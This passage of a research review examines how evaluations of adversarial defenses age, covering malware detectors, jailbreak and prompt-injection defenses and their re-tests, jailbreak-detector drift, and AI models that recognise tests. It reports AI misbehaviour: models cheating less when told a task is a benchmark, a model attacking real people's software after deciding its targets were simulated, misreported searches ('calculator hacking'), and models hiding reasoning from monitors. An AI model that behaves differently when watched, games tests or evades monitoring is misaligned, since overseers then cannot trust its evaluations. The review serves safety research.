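The full-knowledge attack in the table uses the larger changes. Against small changes, the defense in the second row let only 3% through. Testing only small changes would have made the problem look nearly solved, but a stronger attack of the same kind succeeded three times out of four. Training on altered programs gave no protection against altered images. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can be called robust only with respect to a particular threat.

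The defense trained on altered programs did fairly well over time. Attack success stayed around 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between months. Attack success against the undefended detector was 13%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so a test in a single month could have given a very different impression. But Li and colleagues rebuilt each defense every month, so their study can't show how long one would have lasted without updates. The success rates may also be too low, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught, and the most obvious malware is probably the hardest to disguise.

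### Why language models are harder to test

Carlini worries that people working on language models will repeat this history under worse conditions. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, sets out the argument in detail. It mostly concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email.

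It's easy to check whether an attack has made an image classifier mislabel a picture, but there is no formula for deciding whether a piece of text is harmful. A language model may agree to a dangerous request and then write nonsense, and people without expert knowledge can't always tell. The limits on the attacker are also vague. An image attack has to leave the picture looking the same, but an attack on a language model can use any text, and it isn't obvious which texts should count. For example, if a user supplies a harmful passage and the model repeats it, nobody has learned anything dangerous.

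Attacks on language models are also hard to automate. A program attacking an image classifier can follow the gradient because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but words can't, and harmfulness is hard for a program to maximize. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than programs did, which makes thorough testing slow and expensive. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

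Most researchers let another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense could use the same judge to filter its answers and would then get a perfect score by definition. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them only slightly better than chance on average. Many attacks owed part of their reported success to the judge's mistakes. (The figure exaggerates how bad judges are in general. The people labeled only answers that a first judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right.)

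The rule about upper bounds assumes that every recorded attack success is real. If an unreliable judge counts harmless answers as successes, a defense's score may be lower than its true robustness, and later corrections can raise the score.

### The case for more optimism

Text might be easier to defend than images. An image classifier may take a million continuous numbers as input, while a prompt may have a thousand words, each from a fixed vocabulary, which leaves the attacker far fewer options. When somebody suggested this to Carlini after his talk, he agreed that it could make defense a lot easier. But he said he could tell within two days whether an image defense works, and didn't think anyone in the world could do that for a language model.

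Rando and colleagues discuss a related argument that a language model has an easier task than an image classifier, because it only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while the classifier must label guacamole correctly and never label a cat as guacamole. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions, which makes it difficult to define and test what the model must never output. This seems right for dangerous knowledge, but it has less force when the unwanted behavior is a specific action that a program can check, such as sending an email to a stranger.

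Another reply is that the worst case is too pessimistic. Carlini concedes that image researchers may have chosen too hard a problem by giving the attacker complete access to the model. The choice of attacker can make a large difference. One of Li and colleagues' two attackers succeeded every time, and the other succeeded 13% of the time. The effort an attack takes also matters, as it did in the original spam game. Lowd and Meek remark that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects 1,000 accounts.

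A test against a realistic attacker gives a sensible estimate of losses in the near future if the tester states the attacker's knowledge and resources, but the estimate can go out of date quickly. The realistic attack that beat Li and colleagues' detector 13% of the time succeeded more than 90% of the time against another detector, so the low figure depends on how well the attack suits the target. An attacker who studied the detector might do much better. Worst-case results are less likely to go out of date this way because they don't depend on attackers staying ignorant of the detector.

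### Re-testing language-model defenses

In the largest re-test so far, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but when the attacks were adapted to each defense, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defenses. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so errors by an automated judge can't explain the result. They attribute the low success rates in the original papers to tests that reused fixed collections of old attacks, or ran general-purpose attacks with little computing power and without adapting them to the defense.

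Some of the successful attacks were automated, which slightly weakens the claim that this kind of testing can't be automated. But people did better than the automated attacks. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they succeeded in every scenario, including ones where the fixed attacks had all failed.

In other re-tests, researchers have treated a result as credible only if it came from adaptive attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results against an attacker who knows the defense, and identifies the one defense for which the researchers lacked the resources for such a test. It presents its figures as the outcome of a harder test, not as a correction of the original papers, which is fair to developers who never claimed that their defenses would resist such attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that reported improvements aren't directly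 comparable when the attacks, judges and budgets differ. It recommends testing a defense both with attacks that its developers didn't use in building it and with attacks adapted to it. Passing the first test shows that the defense didn't merely memorize its examples, but is little evidence of how it will perform once attackers respond.

Using a strong attacker doesn't correct every flaw in a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a safeguard's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, depending on which text the safeguard could read during scoring. The attack, prompts and judge were the same in both cases. A tester therefore has to check that the defense gets only the information it would have in real use.

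One re-test had a better outcome for the defender. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) re-tests a defense that restricts what an AI agent may do instead of trying to make the model ignore bad instructions. The attack succeeded 4.2% of the time before the researchers adapted it and 2.6% afterwards. The approach is promising because a rule about actions may still hold when the model has been fooled. But an adapted attack should do at least as well as the ordinary one, and Carlini treats a failure to do so as a warning sign. The difference may be chance, since there were only three runs, or the adapted attack may have been weak.

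## Software and models that notice they are being tested

Some malware authors adapt to the test as well as to the detector. Analysts often examine a suspicious program by running it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does and contains any damage. Some malicious programs check for signs of a sandbox and, if they find any, crash, wait or act like ordinary software instead of doing the damage they would do on a victim's computer.

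Harmful behavior in a sandbox is good evidence that a program is malicious, but harmless behavior is weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspicious programs are malicious, and 60 of those stay harmless in the sandbox. Of the 960 programs that behave harmlessly, about 6% are malicious, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. The figure of 60 is realistic, since published estimates of the share of malware that evades sandboxes range from 40% to 80%.

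### Detectors trained in a sandbox and used outside it

Sandbox records are also the usual training data for behavioral detectors, which classify a program by its actions, such as the files it creates and the processes it starts. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how such detectors do on users' computers. An antivirus vendor had recorded about a million program runs on its customers' Windows machines in the first half of 2018, covering some 900 malware programs and 25,000 harmless ones. Kaya and colleagues added records from two commercial sandboxes for programs of the same period. They trained three kinds of classifier on programs first seen before April 2018, tested them on later ones, and set the false positive rate to 1%. These are the approximate results for the best classifier:

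| Training records | Test records | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Users' computers | 17% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | 49% |

The test set from users' computers had about 400 malware programs and 8,100 harmless ones. At 17% recall, a detector would flag about 68 malware programs and 81 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

Much of the drop came from the mix of malware that reached the behavioral detector on users' computers, rather than from malware that hides. The vendor's simpler defenses had already dealt with the easy cases, so the detector received only programs they couldn't classify. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test set the same mix of malware families as the users' computers, recall fell from 93% to 63%, even though every record still came from a sandbox.

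Most of the remaining drop seems to come from differences between the machines. Harmless programs behave differently in a sandbox too. The launcher for the game platform Roblox starts a game when a player clicks on it, but nobody clicks in a sandbox, and neither sandbox recorded a game. The classifiers also learned quirks of particular sandboxes. One file appeared in the records of 9% of the programs run in one sandbox, all of them malware, but for only 0.2% of programs on users' computers, none of them malware.

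Evasion raised classifiers' scores in sandbox tests. A program that stops early leaves a very short record, so classifiers trained in a sandbox learned to treat short records as a sign of malware. The test counts this as a successful detection even though the record contains no harmful behavior. On users' computers, the classifier loses this clue because the malware runs in full.

A drift detector would have given a warning without waiting for labels. Kaya and colleagues set one to reject 10% of the sandbox records, and it rejected 53% of the malware records and 39% of the harmless ones from users' computers. But even with a stricter setting that rejected 68% of the malware, the classifier's recall on the rest was only 26%. Better training methods raised the earlier figures of 17% and 49% to 22% and 52%. All these results may be slightly optimistic, because the dataset contained so little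 malware that they chose their best classifiers on the test data.

### The argument about AI agents

Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, argue that tests of AI agents have the same weakness as sandboxes. An agent here is a language model that works toward a goal with tools, for example by reading files and running commands. They expect that an agent could come to behave differently in tests under three conditions:

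1. It works over many steps.
2. It can explore its surroundings through its tools and interpret what it finds.
3. Appearing safe is useful, because developers select or deploy agents that appear safe.

An ordinary coding agent already meets the first two, but the third is harder to judge. Developers prefer models that score well on safety tests. This preference could produce models that behave well everywhere or only in tests, and the scores would look the same in either case.

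Aonzo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a chosen trigger appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behavior. The experiment shows that a model can hide behavior until it is triggered, but the researchers had trained the models to do this on purpose. Aonzo and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and they say explicitly that they aren't calling AI agents malware.

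They advise testers to run the same tasks in several versions of the test setting and report the worst result. They also suggest letting the agent work with production-like services, with irreversible actions blocked or held for approval, and comparing its behavior there with its behavior in the standard test. Finally, they recommend repeating audits after release at unpredictable times.

Reporting the worst case follows the same logic as the upper bound on a defense's robustness, but chance inflates the worst result. If an agent misbehaves 5% of the time in all of ten settings, and testers run it 100 times in each, the worst of the ten results will average between 8% and 9%. Testers therefore need to state how many settings they tried and how many times they ran the agent in each. A more serious problem is that the agent might recognize all ten settings as tests, and then even the worst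 result would understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Production-like settings address this problem more directly.

### How often models recognize a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave the field a method that others have since adopted. They showed a model a transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. (Aonzo and colleagues list different authors for this paper, apparently by mistake.)

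In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method and two others on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

| Measure | Alignment evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
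| Model calls the transcript a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model's reasoning considers the oversight process | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The first row shows how well the model recognizes a test when asked. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, this doesn't establish that the model recognized the test while working on the original task. The second row can undercount recognition, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

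Counting how often models mention that they might be in a test can rank them differently from asking them to tell tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage. In its written reasoning, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.5 did slightly better when asked to tell these tests from real use. A developer who only counted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

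More recent figures are higher. In one UK AISI test, described in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

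The 96% counts every case in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, whatever it concluded or did next. Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 is stricter. Its investigators examine the model's internal signals as well as its text, and count a transcript only if awareness of a test seems to have influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes results of 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't give the direction or size of the influence. This is a good objection, because a reader can't tell from the 43% whether the model behaves better or worse in real use than in tests.

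Any such figure also needs a comparison with real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were about the same except in jailbreak tests, which suggests that the other evaluations didn't stand out as tests. In the jailbreak tests, Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which its developers think may be useful.

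Counting mentions will probably become less reliable. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers tell them to, though they still struggle to do this over very long texts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

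### Whether recognition changes behavior

Malware authors write sandbox checks to hide harmful behavior, but a language model may recognize a test and still act as it would have anyway. Souly and colleagues often saw models mention a possible test, continue the task and later reason as if the situation were real.

A little algebra separates the two questions. Let q be the share of test cases that a model takes for tests, and q′ the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Let b₁ be its rate of bad behavior when it believes it is in a test, and b₀ its rate otherwise. If the cases are alike in every other way, then

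rate in tests − rate in real use = (q − q′) × (b₁ − b₀).

Suppose a model believes it is being tested in 90% of test cases and 5% of real cases. If it misbehaves 5% of the time regardless of what it believes, the test gives the correct rate of 5%. If it misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes the case is real and never when it believes it is being tested, the test gives 0.5%, while the true rate in use is 4.75%. Evasive malware is like the second model. The recognition figures in the last section are estimates of q and q′, which are the same for both models. The models differ only in b₁ and b₀. cheema calls the extent to which a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use "evaluation invariance". Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same way in both, but may say that it suspects a test.

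Experiments that change a model's belief about whether it is being tested give an idea of b₁ − b₀, and the results vary a lot. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem manipulated models' internal signals for test awareness and found that safety-related behavior shifted, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the model. Other researchers have since found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, though this is only a correlation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of openly available models, found that detecting a test and changing behavior do not always occur together, but it still warns that safety scores become optimistic upper bounds when models can detect tests.

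Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap at OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure made a large difference, and correct and incorrect objectives shifted the results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong objective most often, so some of the failures may come from a model misunderstanding what the testers want. As with the malware detectors, a gap between test and real use does not necessarily mean that a system is concealing its behavior.

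One recent result looks more like the malware case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across peralice's collection of such tasks, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed to tempt it. If that pattern holds up, a low rate of cheating on the tempting tasks would be little evidence of how a model behaves on other work.

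peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison with and without the added line covers only one task. It also doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen. The added line told the models what the benchmark measured as well as that they were in one, and it was information about the objective that mattered in the OpenAI experiments. Running the task with a line that mentioned a benchmark but not its purpose would help to separate the two.

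These experiments would be easier to interpret if researchers knew for certain when a model had classified its situation as a test. Some researchers have therefore built a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. It adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code in tests but not in real use. When the researchers shifted its internal signals toward "real use", it added fewer hints. This suggests that the method works at least to some extent on a model whose test and real-use behavior is already known, though a difference that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find.

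A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, a problem malware authors rarely face. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This seems right, because a model that is willing to attack targets it believes are simulated will harm real people when it is wrong.

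### Tests made from real conversations

Instead of estimating the effect of recognition, testers can try to make tests that a model can't tell from real use. Williams and colleagues do this by simulating a deployment:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this, and remove identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
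3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and another model counts the known kinds.
4. After release, they repeat the same counts on real conversations and compare them with the predictions.

On all three measures of evaluation awareness, the simulated conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. The fourth step is equally valuable because it turns a safety test into a forecast that can be proved wrong. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations to study four releases of GPT-5 models. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories.

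The simulation was less successful at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than a no-change assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the measure chosen in advance. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

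The simulation measures what Perdomo and colleagues call decoupled risk, because it scores the new model on conversations shaped by the old one. Users may ask a more capable model for different things. Williams and colleagues estimated the effect of this change by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on older ones. Changes in the conversations would have put the predictions off by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and the larger errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. This is encouraging, but the models in the study were closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities.

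Agents are harder to simulate, because a reply may depend on files and services that have since changed, and an unreleased model could do real damage if it had access to live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code and a record of the original session. Their method is close to the realistic setting without real consequences that Aonzo and colleagues recommend. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitating model had neither the code nor the record, the third model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

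Testers outside OpenAI don't have access to its conversations. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists simulated deployment as one of its methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

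Testing on a sample of ordinary conversations can't replace the other methods, because such conversations rarely contain the situations that worry people most. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a sample of a million. Testers have to construct these situations, and the subject matter may then make a model suspect a test. Souly and colleagues had this problem with tests modeled on their own staff's use of a coding assistant. On everyday tasks, the best model could tell a test transcript from a real one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the sabotage scenarios, models could still recognize the test, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems to if the same tasks would arouse the same suspicion in real use. Nobody can check that until developers give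 models such tasks outside a test.

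## Jailbreak detection: how a detector aged over nine months

Many companies protect a language model from jailbreaks by running a separate classifier on prompts before they reach it. Like a spam filter, the classifier screens text that outsiders write and change over time. A decline in its performance therefore shows that users' prompts have changed, not that the model's behavior has. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested one such classifier the way malware researchers test theirs, on dated examples in time order.

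### Where the dated prompts came from

Chatbot companies rarely publish their traffic, so Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from three public sources, all dated between February and December 2023. They included only "universal" jailbreaks, reusable texts with a slot for any harmful request.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted such texts and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 texts and a record of their votes from archived snapshots of the site. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the draws imitated novices, who pick a text in proportion to its total votes, and half imitated experienced users, who follow whatever is gaining votes fastest. Another 900 come from JailbreakHub, an unreliably labeled collection of prompts from online forums. The researchers sorted its 2,674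 distinct prompts, partly by keyword and partly by hand, and found that only about a third were universal jailbreaks. They added a different harmful request to each text that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't rely on memorizing the requests.

The harmless prompts are from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To find jailbreaks among them, Piet and colleagues had a small model answer every prompt, ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation service and read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers the service flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that failed against the small model would have stayed in the harmless set.

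Most of the drift is simulated from real votes, and nobody recorded what people typed on a given day. Nearly all the jailbreaks also come from different sources than the harmless prompts, which can inflate scores and hide drift, as in the Android malware studies.

### Nine months without retraining

Piet and colleagues trained a small language model as a detector on the first month and tested it on the next nine. A random split would have made the test nearly worthless, because most of the jailbreaks reuse the same 76 texts, which would have appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) scored 100% on a random split, in which 70% of the test rows shared their first 50 characters with a training row, but 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to types left out of training.

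With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks that the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed only 2.5% in the last month, less than half as many, so measuring only at the looser setting would understate how much the detector had declined.

The stricter setting is the relevant one because most prompts are harmless. The 54 jailbreaks in WildChat suggest a base rate of at least 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million prompts. At that rate, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the aged detector would catch 2,835 jailbreaks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 74%. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would catch 90 more jailbreaks but raise about 10,000 false alarms, and precision would drop to 23%. Precision would also be a poor measure of the detector's decline. At the 0.1% setting, it would have fallen only from 75% to 74%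 as the number of missed jailbreaks rose from 6 to 165.

The exact size of the rise is uncertain. A false positive rate of 0.1% allows fewer than 20 false alarms on the harmless test prompts, so a few mislabeled prompts could shift the threshold. Over ten training runs, the detector missed an average of 4.2% of jailbreaks across the nine months, give or take two percentage points. The figure for the last month comes from a single run.

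An operator also has to choose the threshold in advance, and the false-positive rate it was set for may not hold on real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on curated instructions so that detectors would flag 5% of harmless prompts. One of these detectors flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it protected. Setting the threshold on real traffic removed most of the excess false positives but exposed kinds of attack that the detectors mostly missed.

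### Retraining on the detector's own verdicts

People can't label every prompt a chatbot receives. Piet and colleagues therefore let the detector label its own training data:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the detector learns from them.
2. The detector classifies the following week's prompts.
3. Its verdicts go into the training set as if they were correct labels.
4. A new detector learns from everything collected so far and classifies the next week.

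Over the nine months, this reduced missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining with a human label for every prompt did no better. Monthly retraining was enough, since the weekly and monthly versions both missed 0.3% of jailbreaks in the last month.

It works because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A slightly altered jailbreak still looks enough like the old ones for the detector to flag it, and the next version learns the alteration. But this depends on a good start, as the shares of missed jailbreaks show:

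| Human labels at the start | False positive rate | Never retrained | Weekly, own verdicts | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One month | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

After only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, and at 1% it did worse than a detector that was never retrained. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, retraining the self-trained detector monthly instead of weekly raised its miss rate from 2.7% to 4.4%, about the same as never retraining.

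### How errors feed back

Suppose a new kind of jailbreak turns up in 100 prompts one week. If the detector flags 80 of them, the next version is trained on 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones, and will probably catch more. If it flags only 10, the next version gets 90 examples that train it to let the new kind through.

Piet and colleagues ran into milder forms of this. To save computing power, they retrained the detector only on the half of the prompts it was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly worse than without retraining. Selecting uncertain cases works when analysts label them, but the detector's own verdicts are most often wrong on those cases. Another detector, which needed less computing power because only its final layer learned, missed 3.6% without retraining, 4.4% after retraining on its own verdicts, and 0.1%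 with human labels.

Malware researchers call this "self-poisoning". *DroidEvolver* (2019) introduced a self-updating Android detector whose wrong verdicts accumulated in this way. *MORPH* (2024) reports that self-updating lowered the F1 score of an improved version of that detector by 2.65%, and *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that errors spread rapidly when drift is severe. The better result on the jailbreak data is probably due more to slow drift than to anything special about language.

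One compromise is to use a few human labels first. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), analysts label the most informative new samples, and the detector learns from those, then labels the samples it is confident about. An operator of a jailbreak detector could do the same and also check accepted prompts at random.

### Finding jailbreaks by what they do

Self-training is no help against a technique that looks like nothing in the training data. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, active monitoring, that goes by a prompt's effect instead of its wording:

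1. A moderation service checks the model's answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops.
2. Another language model separates the prompt into a reusable text and the request inside it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the reusable text and gives the results to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the prompt counts as a jailbreak.

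The different kinds of harm are meant to rule out prompts that always lead back to one topic, such as a long violent story. A text that works for five unrelated kinds of harm is almost certainly a universal jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. The self-trained detector caught more of these jailbreaks. On two automated attack methods absent from the data, active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. In the main data, active monitoring also caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed.

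Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for analysts, because its false positive rate is too high for automatic retraining. This seems right, since the two methods fail for different reasons and an analyst learns more from a disagreement between them than from either verdict alone. But active monitoring can also miss jailbreaks, including those written for a single request and those that work on the protected model but not on the test model.

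### An attacker who isn't trying to beat the detector

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to get around it. They leave out multi-turn conversations, and people wrote all the attacks in the training and test data. These people were trying to get past the chatbots of 2023, so the drift is adversarial toward the chatbots but not toward the detector under test. The 0.3% is an estimate of what a detector would miss among jailbreaks that circulate publicly, and is little guide to what it would miss from someone who sets out to defeat it.

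More skilled attackers still succeed. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time UK AISI needed to get past some models' safeguards had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, but that its testers had defeated every system they tried. Self-training also exposes the detector to poisoning by anyone who can send many prompts that it wrongly accepts.

### Safety classifiers in use since then

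*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor put into service on March 30, 2026. By June, 15 new threats had got past it. For each one, staff confirmed the problem and supplied at least 30 examples, other language models generated about 4,000 training samples, and the company trained a new version. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, and 14 of the 15 succeeded.

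Ming and colleagues report F1 scores for six of the threats, three new ways of disguising a request and three new kinds of harmful content. These are averages:

| Version | Six new threats | Six public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2026 | 58 | 85 |
| After six updates | 98 | 87 |

A company that tracked only the public benchmarks would have seen almost no difference between the two versions. The six threats were chosen from those the classifier had failed on, so the 58 doesn't measure how fast it aged in general. The classifier was too lenient on gambling, where it missed more than half of the harmful prompts, and too strict on role-playing, where it caught 97% of the harmful prompts but wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless ones.

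Training on earlier threats gave only modest protection against later ones. On the last of the six threats, F1 rose from 58 to 69 over five updates, and it reached 97 only when the company trained on that threat. These scores may be slightly optimistic, because the company seems to have also used them to decide whether a version was ready for release. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step because it makes the process harder to poison.

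Other evidence suggests that public benchmarks overstate protection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the classifier that did best on public prompts scored 91.0% on them but only 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. The public prompts may have been in its training data, or the new ones may have been harder.

The longest dated record so far covers prompt injections. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 distinct injections from web pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and sorted them by type, position on the page and goal. By the end of 2025 they had seen 481 combinations, and the next three quarters added 42, 72 and 19 more. Most of the change therefore came from familiar attacks becoming more or less common, the kind of drift that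 self-training can follow. But the pages were selected using a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, so the record would omit any attack that neither flagged.

New attacks remain difficult to detect. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compute a p-value for each incoming attack against every known attack method. Their system raises an alarm when the best-matching method fits the last ten prompts poorly three times in a row. It detected 46% of unseen methods, and a version that used the whole history detected 65%. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, got an alarm in 87% of tests, but the tests used artificial changes from harmless to mostly harmful prompts. Leong notes that this doesn't measure loss of accuracy.

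### When the protected model changes

Piet and colleagues treated the protected model as fixed, but companies replace their models every few months. These changes matter most for detectors that use a model's internal signals. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated an update by adding noise to these signals. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 or more to about 0.5, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

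The paper describes the noise as a shift of about one degree, but by its own formula, random noise at that setting would rotate an 896-dimensional signal by about 30 degrees. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a tiny update would break a detector. The paper's advice to retest such detectors with labeled data after every model update is still sensible.

The services that researchers use for labeling can also change. *JailbreaksOverTime* used OpenAI's moderation service to find hidden jailbreaks and judge answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) ran the same texts repeatedly through that service and several language models in the summer of 2025, and found unannounced changes in moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores from Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text,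 changed enough between periods to alter the ranking of the tested models. Researchers who track a detector for years with such a service need to rescore a fixed set of old answers each time so that they don't mistake a change in the service for a change in the attacks.

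## Alignment benchmarks: how they age and who retires them

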